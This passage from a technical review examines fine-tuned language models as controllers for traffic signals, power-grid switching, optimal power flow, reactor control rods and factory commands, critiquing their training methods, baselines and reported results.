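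This method uses more of the critic's information than a ranking does, but dividing by the standard deviation removes the scores' overall scale. If the scores were −8.00, −8.00, −8.01 and −8.03, the advantages would be the same, although the choice of phase would hardly matter. The criticism of LightGPT therefore also applies in part to *DGLight*.

In the published settings, an answer with no readable phase gets a reward of 0, which is higher than any negative score. If answer 4 had been unreadable, its advantage would have been +1.72 and the three valid answers would all have had negative advantages. Training would then favour unreadable answers. The results show no sign of this, possibly because LightGPT rarely makes formatting mistakes or because the code handles unreadable answers differently.

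### Did the extra training help?

The next table gives average travel times in seconds. It includes two sets of results for the 8B LightGPT, one from Lai and colleagues and one from a new run in the dissertation.

| Controller | Jinan 1 | Jinan 2 | Jinan 3 | Hangzhou 1 | Hangzhou 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-pressure | 281.58 | 273.20 | 265.75 | 325.33 | 347.74 |
| Advanced-CoLight | 274.67 | 268.25 | 260.66 | 304.47 | 329.16 |
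| LightGPT-8B, original result | 275.10 | 268.81 | 262.29 | 311.72 | 333.85 |
| LightGPT-8B, new run | 277.38 | 270.14 | 262.67 | 316.12 | 333.95 |
| *DGLight* | 275.92 | 269.68 | 262.16 | 316.59 | 333.14 |

Compared with the new run of LightGPT, *DGLight* shortened trips by 0.2% to 0.5% on four flows and lengthened them by 0.1% on Hangzhou 1. These differences are too small to establish an improvement. LightGPT's original and new results differ by more than four seconds on Hangzhou 1, and the original result is better than *DGLight*'s on three of the five flows. When Zhao and colleagues ran an 8B LightGPT with five random seeds, under somewhat different conditions, the standard deviation was 1.2 seconds on Jinan 1 and 2.9 on Hangzhou 1, while the largest gain in the dissertation is 1.5 seconds.

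Advanced-CoLight had shorter trips than *DGLight* on all five flows. Max-pressure had longer trips than *DGLight*, but its waits were shorter on four flows and nearly the same on the fifth. A second round of training had no clear benefit, as it made trips shorter on two flows and longer on three.

The dissertation also includes a version without a critic. It copies the simulator's current state, tries different combinations of phases across the network, and adds up the rewards over the next three or six decisions. Trips were longer on all five traffic flows with models trained this way than with the LightGPT model they started from. One likely reason is that the method varies the phases at every intersection at the same time, so a good decision at one intersection can get a low score because of a bad decision at another.

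### Does the written reasoning drive the choice?

A language model writes its reasoning before it names a phase, so the reasoning can affect the choice, but it could also be a plausible account of a choice the model would have made anyway. Zhao and colleagues tested this with their model, which reasons in six steps covering matters such as local demand, congestion on the roads ahead and how long each phase has waited. They deleted each step in turn and measured how much the probabilities of the four phases changed. A step's importance is its change divided by the sum of the changes for all six steps.

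The most important steps were the ones about the traffic conditions that determined the best phase. When that condition was congestion ahead, for example, deleting the step about it changed the probabilities most. This is evidence that the model uses the relevant part of its reasoning, but it doesn't show how much the reasoning matters overall. Importance is a share of the total change, so a step that accounts for 0.003 of 0.005 has the same importance (60%) as one that accounts for 0.3 of 0.5. In the first case, the model would almost always choose the same phase without any reasoning.

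The prompt is another reason for caution, because it already names the phase that max-pressure would choose. In the answer that Zhao and colleagues print, the model writes six steps and then selects that phase, which it could have copied from the prompt. The reasoning can improve the choice only when the model has a good reason to select a different phase.

The training of LightGPT and *DGLight* does little to make the reasoning accurate. In the ranking stage and in GRPO, the score depends only on the chosen phase, so training rewards whatever text comes before a correct choice. *DGLight* may contain an example, a sample answer in which the model reports no waiting vehicles and four approaching in the east-west through lanes, one from the east and three from the west. A sample prompt elsewhere in the dissertation gives the same totals, but one of the three western vehicles is already waiting.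 If the prompt and the answer belong together, the model missed the only waiting vehicle at the intersection, chose the right phase anyway, and would have received full reward.

Zhao and colleagues measured this problem by planting mistakes in reasoning from 100 traffic states, either reversing true statements about the traffic or replacing the final choice with a worse one. A reward based only on the final choice pushed 22% of the steps in the wrong direction, reinforcing false steps or discouraging correct ones. Their method instead uses software to check each statement against the vehicle counts. A step with a false statement scores −1, and any other step scores the share of the teacher's key statements that it contains. This pushed every step in the right direction, but the mistakes were artificial and the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was also the teacher model.

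Rewarding accurate reasoning steps also improved traffic control. On Hangzhou 1, trips took 334 seconds when the model was trained on the final choice alone and 321 seconds when it was also rewarded for accurate steps. The complete method, which also uses the importance of each step, reduced this to 315 seconds. These results suggest that better reasoning leads to better choices, but they don't prove it, because copying the teacher's key statements also gives the model more information about what the teacher considered important.

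The evidence for LightGPT is weaker. Lai and colleagues asked four traffic police officers, nine experienced drivers and two AI specialists to review its answers in five situations, and all of them approved of the reasoning and the decisions. But the reviewers could judge only whether an explanation was sensible, not whether it caused the choice. In several of the printed answers, LightGPT repeats the prompt's advice about long queues and then chooses the phase with the most waiting vehicles. If it always did this, it would make the same choices as the short program from the previous section, but more slowly. Training the same model on GPT-4's choices without the reasoning would test directly whether the reasoning matters. If that model controlled traffic equally well, the reasoning would be useful for operators but unnecessary for control.

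### What the model inherits from its critic

Training on a critic's scores can pass the critic's mistakes on to the language model. In the filtered imitation data, every example ends with the phase that the critic scored highest, so whenever GPT-4 was right and the critic was wrong, filtering removed the better decision. Lai and colleagues argue that LightGPT is not bound to the critic's top-scoring phase, because the ranking stage uses the model's own answers and never supplies a correct one. This is true of the ranking stage but not of the imitation data.

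In ordinary traffic, this probably did little harm to the larger models. They performed almost as well without the filter, and the filter and ranking stage together saved them one to five seconds on Hangzhou 1. Most of what they learned came from GPT-4. Waiting times also suggest little harm. The critic shares Advanced-CoLight's aim of reducing queues, and its design comes from the same line of research, yet LightGPT from Llama2-13B had shorter waits than Advanced-CoLight on all five flows. Qwen2-0.5B depended much more on the filter, so it may have learned more of the critic's mistakes.

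*DGLight* depends more on its critic, which supplies its entire training signal. The dissertation argues that the model did more than copy the critic's judgement, because it improved more on traffic flows the critic had never seen than on Hangzhou 1. But the differences are half a percent or less, so random variation could produce the same pattern. A later section covers transfer to other cities and much heavier traffic.

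Two features of the method could also reduce performance on familiar roads. First, the critic uses detailed information from neighbouring intersections, while the prompt gives only the total number of incoming vehicles for each neighbour. Two situations can therefore have identical prompts but different best phases according to the critic, in which case the model can learn only a compromise. Second, the simulator carries out the best of four answers during training, as chosen by the critic. In use, the model gives only one answer, and its mistakes can lead to traffic states that the critic's selection helped it avoid in training.

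Even with more accurate scores, the critic can only estimate the reward that its designers chose. If that reward is based on queue length, an ambulance counts as one vehicle and a pedestrian doesn't count at all. A language model may know from its general training that an ambulance should go first, but the scores would not reward it for acting on that knowledge.

Zhao and colleagues simulate the result of each phase and choose the one that leads to the best traffic across the network, instead of using a learned critic. They vary the phase at one intersection at a time while the others follow a fixed rule, so each score reflects a single decision. This removes the critic's estimation errors, but the best phase still depends on the simulator, on how far ahead it runs, and on neighbouring signals behaving as they did in the simulation.

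## Fine-tuning for power grids, reactors and factories

LightGPT learned from GPT-4, so its training examples were only as good as GPT-4's judgement and the critic's estimates. Training examples for power grids and reactors can be checked more strictly, because engineers have equations for both. Software can use these equations to calculate a good action or test a proposed one. A model can then learn from the results, although the calculations also rely on simplifications.

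### Disconnecting lines to keep the power on

In extreme weather, electric utilities sometimes switch off power lines that might start a wildfire. The remaining lines then have to carry the power that used to flow through the disconnected ones. If they would overload, the operator may have to cut off some customers. Chehade and Zhu (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, trained a model to decide what the operator should do after such a shutoff.

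Disconnecting even more lines can sometimes help, because operators can't choose which path the power takes. Under a common simplification, the flow on a line depends on the voltage angles θ₁ and θ₂ at its two ends and on its reactance x, which measures how strongly the line opposes alternating current:

flow = (θ₁ − θ₂) / x

Two parallel lines have the same voltage angles at their ends, so a line with half the reactance carries twice the power. Suppose two parallel lines supply a city that needs 100 megawatts (MW). The first has a reactance of 1 and a limit of 50 MW, and the second has a reactance of 2 and a limit of 100 MW. When the first line reaches its limit, the second carries only 25 MW, so the city gets 75 MW. If the operator disconnects the first line, the second can carry all 100 MW.

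On a large grid, finding the best lines to disconnect is an optimization problem. Chehade and Zhu's solver minimizes this cost:

cost = Σ c_g · P_g + γ · Σ S_i

Here P_g is the output of generator g, c_g is its cost per megawatt, S_i is the unserved demand at junction i, and γ is the penalty for each unserved megawatt. The solution must respect the limits of every generator and line, and it can disconnect at most three lines beyond those in the shutoff. The test grid is a standard research model with 118 junctions and 186 lines, so there are more than a million ways to disconnect up to three lines if none are already off. A good solver doesn't have to check them all, but the calculation can still be slow when operators want to compare many scenarios. Fine-tuning moves the slow calculations to the training stage.

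### Imitating the solver, then learning about voltage

Chehade and Zhu started from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. The prompt lists the lines in each of nine corridors (groups of nearby lines), marks those the shutoff has disconnected, and states how many more the model may disconnect. The model must answer in a small fixed grammar. For example, "open(S6:135)" disconnects line 135 in corridor 6, and "do_nothing" leaves the grid as it is. Software flags any answer that breaks the grammar, names a line that is already off, or disconnects too many lines.

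The first stage fine-tunes the model to imitate the solver's plans, using 200 scenarios split between training and testing. The plans always list their lines in the same order, because the imitation loss would otherwise penalize the model for naming the right lines in a different order.

The solver's simplified equations leave out voltage levels, so a plan that is optimal for the solver can still cause voltage problems. The second stage addresses this. The model from the first stage writes several plans for each scenario, and software runs a full alternating-current (AC) calculation of the voltages that each plan would produce. It then scores each plan:

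voltage penalty = Σ |V_i − 1|

V_i is the voltage at junction i as a fraction of its nominal value. Junctions at 1.02, 0.97 and 1.00 would give a penalty of 0.05. Chehade and Zhu's general formula can ignore small deviations, but their tests counted every deviation. A lower penalty therefore means that voltages are closer to nominal, but not necessarily that fewer junctions are outside their permitted range.

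From these scores, they built 440 pairs of a better and a worse plan and trained the model with direct preference optimization, which has this loss:

preference loss = −log σ(β · [Δ − Δ_ref])

Δ is the log-probability of the better plan minus that of the worse one, and Δ_ref is the same difference under the first-stage model. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β, here 0.1, sets how strongly the preferences count. When training starts, Δ equals Δ_ref and the loss is 0.69. If training raises Δ by 10, the loss falls to 0.31. LightGPT's ranking stage also compared better and worse answers, but it ranked them using a learned critic's estimates, whereas this method uses the AC calculation.

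### What the grid model gained

The results are mostly given in charts, so the comparison below is partly in words. An AC failure means the full calculation found no workable set of voltages for the plan.

| Policy | AC failures | Cost | Voltage penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained GPT-4.1 mini | Half of scenarios | Higher than after fine-tuning | Not compared |
| After imitation | Below 10% | Lower | Higher than after the second stage |
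| After imitation and preference training | Below 10% | About the same as after imitation | Lowest median |
| Small neural network | Lowest of the four | Low median, but some very costly plans | Higher than the model after both stages |

Fine-tuning clearly helped, but the untrained model had little chance of succeeding because the prompt leaves out demand, line limits and reactances, which a model needs to work out where power will flow. The 50% failure rate is therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-4.1 mini can reason about power grids. The fine-tuned model could learn from the solver's examples which lines matter on this grid, but it would probably need new examples for a different grid.

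The neural network, with one hidden layer and trained on the same solver plans, had fewer AC failures than either fine-tuned language model, but the language models produced fewer very costly plans. After preference training, the language model also had better voltages. The network received no voltage training, however, so this advantage may come more from the extra data than from using a language model.

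Chehade and Zhu do not report results for the solver's own plans, so it is unclear how much of the solver's performance the model recovered. They also do not include a baseline policy that never disconnects anything, which would show how many of the AC failures, if any, come from the shutoff itself. They describe generating several plans and keeping the best one that passes the checks, but give no results for this step.

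### Writing the problem for the solver

A language model could also write the problem for a solver, which then chooses the action. Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ProOPF*, tested this with optimal power flow, the standard problem of meeting demand at the lowest cost within the grid's limits. The model turns a request in ordinary language into code for MATPOWER, a widely used grid-modelling program. This is not live control, because the model never receives a new grid state resulting from its answer.

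The benchmark has 121 cases in four levels:

| Level | What the model must do | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enter stated numbers | Raise demand at junction 7 by 10% | 36 |
| 2 | Infer which quantities change | A heatwave might make lines sag, so their limits must fall | 30 |
| 3 | Enter stated numbers and extend the problem | Also require the grid to survive the loss of a component | 29 |
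| 4 | Infer the changes and extend the problem | Choose which lines to switch during a heatwave | 26 |

Software runs the model's code, and an answer is correct if the lowest cost the software finds matches the cost from an expert's code. The next table gives the number of correct answers. The models in the first five rows had worked examples in their prompts.

| Model | Level 1 (of 36) | Level 2 (of 30) | Level 3 (of 29) | Level 4 (of 26) |
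|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 12 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 28 | 2 | 11 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 34 | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B, fine-tuned | 27 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2, richer prompt | – | 8 | – | 7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, richer prompt | – | 7 | – | 6 |

Every general-purpose model scored zero on Level 4 with the ordinary prompt, and few did much better on Level 2. Shen and colleagues say this is because the models can't turn a phrase such as "heavy load" into numbers, but neither level requires this. The model writes a function with named blanks, and the testing software fills in the numbers. The model only has to work out which quantities change and in which direction, and then write code that runs.

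The required inferences can still be hard to guess. In one printed example, factories at junction 3 use less power at night, the voltage at junction 8 is high, and the operator must disconnect equipment at junction 5 that raises the voltage. The expected code lowers the demand at junction 3 and sets the equipment at junction 5 to zero, but it also raises the maximum permitted voltage at junction 8. An engineer might reasonably leave that limit alone, since a high voltage is not in itself a reason to permit a higher one, but a model that did so would not match the expected function. Some of the low scores may therefore come from unfamiliarity with the benchmark's conventions.

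Coding mistakes were another cause. Most models recognized in 60% to 72% of the relevant cases that they had to extend the problem, but often failed to write working code to do so. GPT-5.2's code often didn't run, but it was usually correct when it did.

Fine-tuning would help with both the conventions and the code. Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on 12,000 examples, which they generated by choosing a change to a grid and having a language model write a matching request and program. Experts supplied the links between events and grid quantities. The fine-tuned model solved 46 of the 121 cases, compared with 18 before training and 45 for Gemini 3.0 Pro. Its Level 1 score rose from 8 correct answers after 4,000 examples to 18 after 8,000 and 27 after 12,000. It also solved 26 of 36 similar tasks about grids that were not in the training data. Those tasks include all their numbers, so the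 code changes little from one grid to another.

A better prompt achieved about as much as fine-tuning on Level 2 and more on Level 4. The richer prompt in the last two rows includes sample code for common extensions and guidelines for translating descriptions into changes. With this prompt, GPT-5.2 went from solving none of the 26 Level 4 cases to solving seven, while the fine-tuned Qwen3-30B solved three. GPT-5.2 is a stronger model, and a difference of four cases is small, but its improvement suggests that GPT-5.2 mainly lacked information that an engineer could write down. It still got 19 cases wrong.

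### When several actions are right

A grid request in this benchmark has one expected result, but a reactor can reach the same power through several movements of its control rods. The rods absorb neutrons, so inserting them lowers the power and withdrawing them raises it. They move in groups called banks.

A model trained to minimize its distance from recorded commands has trouble when several different commands are correct. Suppose one recorded command reaches the target by moving bank 2 from position 100 to 80 and leaving bank 1 at 180, while another does so by moving bank 1 from 180 to 120 and leaving bank 2 at 100. A model that minimizes the average squared error will predict the midpoint, with bank 1 at 150 and bank 2 at 90. But a rod usually has little effect over the first part of its travel, so bank 1 might contribute almost nothing at 150. Bank 2 has moved only half as far as it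 should, so the predicted command misses the target.

Lee and colleagues make this argument against conventional training and judge their reactor model by the power it reaches, not by how closely it matches a recorded command. However, they use this measure only for testing, and they train the model to predict the text of recorded commands, as in imitation fine-tuning. Predicting text avoids the midpoint problem because a language model can give each of the two commands a 50% probability and then write one of them in full. The deeper problem remains, because the imitation loss still penalizes a different correct command. The loss would also be the same for a nearly correct number and a dangerous one if the model gave the recorded number the same probability in both cases.

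### From 1,000 to 100,000 simulated scenarios

Lee and colleagues used SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million weights, less than a twentieth the size of the 8B traffic models. They trained it on scenarios from KOMODO, a simulator of pressurized-water reactors. Every scenario starts with control-rod bank 1 fully withdrawn at position 180 and bank 2 partly inserted at 100. The model receives the target power and writes a position, a time and a speed for each bank. The simulator carries out the command and returns the final power.

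The model had two training phases. It first learned what a valid command looks like from rod commands without power levels. It then learned to connect commands with target powers through low-rank adaptation. A version that skipped the first phase came within 5% of the target in only 0.3% of runs. The first phase also gave the model more training overall, so this comparison doesn't prove that the order matters.

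Lee and colleagues trained separate versions on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 scenarios and tested each on 2,000 new runs.

| Measure | 1,000 scenarios | 10,000 scenarios | 100,000 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final power within 1% of target | 6.0% | 26.2% | 92.0% |
| Final power within 5% of target | 36.9% | 83.9% | 97.4% |
| Runs that missed by more than 10% | 771 | 89 | 0 |
| Average distance from the recorded bank 1 position, when only bank 1 moved | 26.3 steps | 27.4 steps | 27.0 steps |

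The last row comes from a separate test on recorded commands. As the training data grew, the model got no closer to the recorded bank 1 positions but became far better at reaching the target power. This is good evidence that distance from a recorded command is the wrong way to judge a reactor controller.

The worst errors improved along with the average, and they matter more in a reactor than at an intersection. Lee and colleagues estimate that the variance of the error fell about 500-fold, from 250 to 0.5 squared percentage points, but their other figures imply a smaller fall. In the largest version, 53 runs missed by more than 5%, and the worst 1% of runs missed by at least 7.2%. Given those misses and an average error of 0.61%, the variance must be at least about 0.75, so it fell at most about 330-fold.

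### How hard was the reactor task?

Lee and colleagues compared their model with two simple rules that mostly move bank 2, in proportion to the requested change in power. The rule with one fixed multiplier came within 5% of the target in 40.7% of runs, and the rule with six multipliers for different kinds of change did so in 75.8%. Most of the second rule's failures were large power reductions, where it succeeded in only 16.9% of runs because inserting bank 2 further had little effect. A program that also moved bank 1 in those cases might close much of the gap. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their rules are weaker than modern control methods and plan to compare their model with better ones.

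An even simpler program, a lookup table, could be a serious competitor to the language model, but the paper does not include one among its baselines. Every main test starts from the same state, so the target power is the only input that varies. A program could find the training scenario that ended closest to the target and reuse its command. Because the simulator gives the same result each time, the error would be no larger than the gap between the target and the nearest recorded power. If 1,000 scenarios were spread evenly over changes from −50% to +50%, neighbouring results would be only 0.1 percentage points apart, so the lookup table might do better with 1,000 scenarios than the language model did with 100,000.

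The task became harder for the model when more inputs varied. Lee and colleagues trained one version for final readings taken anywhere between 60 and 100 seconds, instead of at a fixed time, and it came within 1% of the target in 22.4% of runs and within 5% in 83.4%. They trained another version on two of the many states a real reactor can start from, the usual position and its mirror image (bank 1 at 100 and bank 2 at 180). It came within 1% in 67.3% of runs from the usual position and 58.4% from the mirrored one.

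The reactor results show that a small model can learn this task, but they leave open whether a larger general-purpose model would fail at it. The comparison included no general-purpose models, and the benchmark scores that Lee and colleagues cite against such models come from questions about videos.

### Why the model mostly moved one bank

In the training data, about 30% of the commands moved only bank 1, 30% only bank 2, 30% both at once, and 10% one after the other. In testing, the version trained on 100,000 scenarios moved only bank 2 in 76.1% of runs and moved a single bank in 96.1%. Lee and colleagues interpret this as the model discovering which strategy is most reliable.

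The evidence for that interpretation is weak. The version trained on 1,000 scenarios already moved only bank 2 in 78% of runs, although fewer than half of those commands came within 5% of the target. The model was also trained only on successful examples, which included no failures to show which strategies were risky.

A simpler explanation is the starting position. Bank 1 starts fully withdrawn, so it can only lower the power, and any increase has to come from withdrawing bank 2. In the test with two starting positions, the share of runs that moved only bank 1 rose from 18% to 41% when bank 1 was the partly inserted one. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has learned to prefer the bank with the stronger effect. They may be right, but when bank 1 was partly inserted, the model also had to use it for every increase.

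Of the model's 53 misses in the 2,000 main runs, 52 occurred when it moved both banks at once. It did this in 75 runs and came within 5% of the target in only 23 of them. All of the misses were on requests to change power by less than 10%, where a large coordinated movement should be least necessary. This fits poorly with Lee and colleagues' suggestion that the model uses such movements only for targets that simpler ones can't reach. For the smallest requests, leaving the rods alone would have met the 5% criterion. A filter that rejected every simultaneous movement would have stopped the 52 bad commands, but also 23 good ones.

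Lee and colleagues describe their tests as closed-loop, but the model gives one command and gets no feedback on how the reactor responds, so it can't correct a mistake. The tests cover normal operation in simulation, with no faulty sensors or worn equipment, and the model doesn't estimate its uncertainty. For these reasons, they present it as one possible component of a larger system with its own monitoring and safeguards. They also applied the same training method to a second, simpler reactor simulator, where more than 94% of runs came within 1% of the target. The method can therefore work with different equations, but they had to retrain the model on the new simulator.

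### Factory commands and the unusual cases

Factories often lack a solver that can calculate the right response to every event. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) describes models trained instead on pairs of events and commands collected on a production system. A model reads a sequence of events, such as a part arriving at a holder on a conveyor, and writes the next command, such as one to read the part's identification tag.

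The test has 100 cases. The published percentages imply that 68 are routine operations, which follow written procedures, and 32 are exceptions, such as missing parts and failed sensors. A command counts as correct if it matches the reference answer. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

| Model | Routine, before | Routine, after | Exceptions, before | Exceptions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 41% | 100% |
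| Llama-3-70B | 87% | 94% | 50% | 97% |
| Llama-3-8B | 53% | 99% | 3% | 91% |
| Qwen2-7B | 63% | 97% | 69% | 97% |
| Mistral-7Bx8 | 34% | 61% | 19% | 9% |

GPT-4o already handled every routine case before fine-tuning, so all of its improvement came from exceptions. One of the printed mistakes suggests that the models didn't know which responses the factory preferred. When a conveyor failed to move forward, a model ran it in reverse for two seconds to clear a possible jam, while the reference answer was to alert a supervisor. This resembles the reasoned deviations from the handbook in Yuan and colleagues' cockpit tests. The reversal might have worked or might have damaged something, but the score doesn't reflect the outcome because it is based only on whether the command matches the reference. Fine-tuning can teach a model the factory's preferred response even if others would also be safe.

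It is less clear whether the high scores on exceptions would carry over to new kinds of fault. The training pairs come from operating the same kind of system, so they may include exceptions much like those in the test. If they do, the models may have learned a list of known faults and responses, which an ordinary program could also store. Excluding one type of fault from the training data would make the test more informative.

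The Mistral model's overall score rose from 29% to 45% after fine-tuning, but its score on exceptions fell from 19% to 9%, or from six correct answers out of 32 to three. With so few exceptions, the drop could be due to chance. Even so, an operator who looked only at the overall score would have missed that the model got 29 of the 32 exceptions wrong after training.

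## What happens under unfamiliar conditions

Unfamiliar conditions can involve a change in scale or place, such as heavier traffic, another city or a larger road network. The controller still reads the same kinds of numbers and chooses from the same actions. They can also involve a new kind of event, such as an approaching ambulance, a crash that closes a lane or a failed sensor. In those cases, the most important fact may be missing from the usual numbers or recorded incorrectly. Most of the good results for fine-tuned traffic models come from tests of changes in scale or place.

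### Another city, more intersections and heavier traffic

Lai and colleagues trained the 13B version of LightGPT and several reinforcement-learning controllers on one ordinary traffic flow, either Jinan 1 or Hangzhou 1, then tested them on traffic they had not trained on. The paper reports most of its results in charts, so the table describes them in words.

| Test | What changed | Reinforcement-learning controllers | LightGPT |
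|---|---|---|---|
| Another city | Trained in Jinan and tested in Hangzhou, or the reverse | Clearly worse than after training in the test city | Consistently ahead of them |
| New York | 196 intersections instead of 12 | Most did much worse than max-pressure | Shortest trips and waits |
| Extreme traffic | 24,000 vehicles in an hour | Worse than max-pressure | Consistently ahead of them |
| A full day | 58,200 vehicles in 24 hours, with two rush hours | Worse than max-pressure | Shortest trips and waits |

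In New York, vehicles waited 57.8% and 49.8% longer under the best reinforcement-learning methods than under LightGPT. The two figures are presumably for the two traffic flows there. Lai and colleagues again attribute the longer waits to those methods neglecting short queues, but the queue rule in LightGPT's prompt has the same weakness.

The number of intersections also adds little difficulty for LightGPT, because its prompt describes only one intersection. A network of 196 gives it the same task 196 times, though with shorter roads and traffic patterns that are new to it. A controller such as Advanced-CoLight has more to adapt to because it uses information from neighbouring intersections.

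The extreme traffic had about four times as many vehicles as Jinan 1 (6,295) and eight times as many as Hangzhou 1 (2,983), so models trained on Hangzhou 1 faced a larger increase than the roughly fourfold one Lai and colleagues describe. Arrivals were also steadier, at about 1,930 to 2,100 vehicles every five minutes compared with 255 to 671 on Jinan 1, so the controllers had to cope with heavy traffic but not with sudden surges.

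The 24,000 vehicles are probably more traffic than the roads can carry. *Virtual Traffic Police* assumes that a lane can discharge 1,800 vehicles an hour on green. At that rate, the two lanes in a phase could release 2 × 1,800 × 30/35, or about 3,100 vehicles an hour. If each vehicle went through just two of Jinan's 12 intersections without turning right, each intersection would have to serve 4,000 on average. Queues would then grow under any controller, though a better one could slow their growth.

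The full-day test is unfamiliar mainly because its traffic is light. It averages 201 arrivals every five minutes, fewer than in the quietest five minutes of Jinan 1. The reinforcement-learning controllers did worse than max-pressure here too, so heavy traffic isn't the only condition that worsens their performance.

### Why a simple rule transfers well

A rule such as longest-queue-first works the same way in any city, whether the queues hold five vehicles or fifty. A neural network trained on one range of vehicle counts may respond badly to counts outside it. If LightGPT mostly follows the queue rule, as its printed answers suggest, we would expect it to transfer well. The short program that serves the longest queue should transfer just as well, but it isn't among the baselines in these tests.

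Max-pressure needs no training, so it is a better comparison than a network trained elsewhere. LightGPT beat it in New York, where Zhang and colleagues had found that longest-queue-first was slightly slower than max-pressure. This might mean that LightGPT does more than follow the longest-queue-first rule, but the two studies used different green times. A controller also doesn't need a language model to handle heavier traffic. Luo and colleagues' system lost under 10% without one in the test at doubled demand described in the first section.

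*DGLight* adds weaker evidence about transfer. On the four flows not used to train its critic, its travel times were slightly shorter than LightGPT's, and its waits were 0.3 to 1.9 seconds shorter. On Hangzhou 1, which was used to train the critic, its waits were 0.6 seconds longer. The critic's scores therefore did no visible harm on the unfamiliar flows, but LightGPT already performed well on all these flows. Running the critic itself in Jinan would show whether the language model had learned something more general than its critic.

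### A closed lane turns the queue rule against itself

Lai and colleagues claim that operators could use LightGPT in most unseen traffic environments without further fine-tuning. Their tests support this only for environments that vehicle counts describe adequately. The prompt has no field for reporting an ambulance or a closed lane, so the model can't respond to either, even if it learned about them in its general training.

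Suppose a crash blocks both left-turn lanes at the example intersection, where seven vehicles are waiting to turn left from the north and south. The queue rule gives them a green light, but nobody can move. After 35 seconds the queue is at least as long, so the same lanes get another green. The rule normally corrects for neglected lanes, because their queues grow until the controller gives them a green light, but here the growing queue makes the controller keep choosing the blocked lanes.

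Max-pressure has the same problem, but its formula offers a way out. An operator who knows about the crash can lower the saturation flow (the discharge rate on green) for the blocked lanes, which reduces their weight in the formula. If the roads ahead are clear, the scores are:

| Weight on the blocked lanes | Score for the blocked left turns (7 queued) | Score for east-west through (5 queued) |
|---|---|---|
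| 1 (normal) | 7 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 |

With a weight of 0.5, the controller chooses correctly until the blocked queue is more than twice as long as the others. With a weight of 0, it does not return to the blocked lanes until the operator restores the weight.

### A general-purpose model as a traffic officer

*Virtual Traffic Police*, from January 2026, gives this job to a general-purpose model. The model receives a written report with the time, place and type of an incident, and it adjusts the weights of an ordinary controller, which still chooses the phases. The researchers tested two such controllers at one simulated intersection: max-pressure and a predictive controller that plans several steps ahead. They used DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o without fine-tuning.

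The full system adds prompt instructions to identify the affected lanes, match them to the right weights and then set the new values. Software also looks up similar past incidents, along with others that had similar effects on traffic. After the model answers, a second language-model call, the verifier, checks that the model changed only the affected lanes, moved their capacity in the right direction and made a change whose size fits the incident. Software saves the answer and the verifier's comments for later use.

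In the published algorithm, the controller uses the new weights whether or not the verifier approves them. The verifier can therefore help when an incident recurs, but it doesn't stop a bad setting the first time.

The collection of past incidents starts with six records, three about crashes and three about roadworks. In one roadworks example, the model gave a completely closed lane a weight of 0.7 with only the basic prompt. Step-by-step instructions lowered this to 0.5, and the retrieved records lowered it to 0. But one of those records contained the instruction to set the blocked lane's weight to 0, so the model only had to apply a known answer to a different lane.

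When a crash blocked a whole approach in heavy traffic, adding a language model cut the average delay from 306 seconds with max-pressure control alone to 263 seconds without records and 232 with the full system. The gain was much smaller for roadworks, where the corresponding delays were 140, 139 and 135 seconds. With the predictive controller in moderate traffic, adding a model with the basic prompt and no records raised the delay during roadworks from 55 to 60 seconds.

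### Ambulances and elderly pedestrians

The researchers then tested two events with no relevant records. In one, ten ambulances passed through the intersection at regular intervals over an hour. In the other, elderly pedestrians crossed at 0.7 metres a second, compared with 1.3 for other pedestrians. Each pair of results below gives DeepSeek-V3 first and GPT-4o second. The basic prompt contains the task and the incident report, but no instruction to reason step by step.

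| Measure and traffic | Ordinary controller | No model | Basic prompt | Full system, first time | Full system, second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance delay (s), heavy | Max-pressure | 97.6 | 65.1 / 71.5 | 5.2 / 71.0 | 0 / 6.3 |
| Ambulance delay (s), moderate | Max-pressure | 9.1 | 12.5 / 11.1 | 3.2 / 8.7 | 1.7 / 4.1 |
| Ambulance delay (s), heavy | Predictive | 50.4 | 65.7 / 47.1 | 4.2 / 28.0 | 1.9 / 5.4 |
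| Ambulance delay (s), moderate | Predictive | 12.4 | 7.8 / 12.8 | 3.2 / 6.3 | 1.3 / 3.8 |
| Elderly crossings completed (%), heavy | Max-pressure | 29.73 | 4.05 / 16.22 | 84.46 / 97.97 | 98.65 / 98.65 |
| Elderly crossings completed (%), heavy | Predictive | 18.92 | 22.97 / 27.70 | 39.86 / 86.49 | 82.88 / 96.62 |

Using a model with the basic prompt gave worse results than using no model in 6 of the 12 comparisons. To put an ambulance first, the model had to find the right lanes and change their weights by the right amount, so general knowledge that ambulances have priority wasn't enough. In a printed example, a model with the basic prompt chose the wrong lanes for an ambulance and changed the weights too little.

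The pedestrian measure is the share of elderly pedestrians who finish crossing while their light is green. Most of the percentages fit a total of 148 crossings, or about five simulated hours at 30 an hour. On that count, 44 people finished in time under max-pressure alone, 6 when DeepSeek-V3 adjusted it with the basic prompt, and 24 when GPT-4o did. The others were still in the road when the green ended, so an ordinary phase that ends too soon could put someone in danger. Lai and colleagues' intersection had no pedestrians, so a poor choice among the permitted phases could cause only delay.

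The minimum green in this test lasts 30 seconds, long enough for an elderly pedestrian to walk 21 metres. To give pedestrians more time, the model has to give more weight to the traffic moving alongside them, which lengthens their shared green. Perhaps the models with the basic prompt treated the pedestrian as an obstruction and lowered the weight instead. That would explain why so few people finished crossing under max-pressure, but the published results don't include the weights for those runs.

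The full system beat the ordinary controller in every case, including on its first attempt at each event. However, GPT-4o's first attempt at the ambulance task in heavy traffic with max-pressure was barely better than its result with the basic prompt (71.0 seconds against 71.5). The tests didn't include a version with step-by-step instructions but no retrieval or verifier, so they don't show which addition improved the results.

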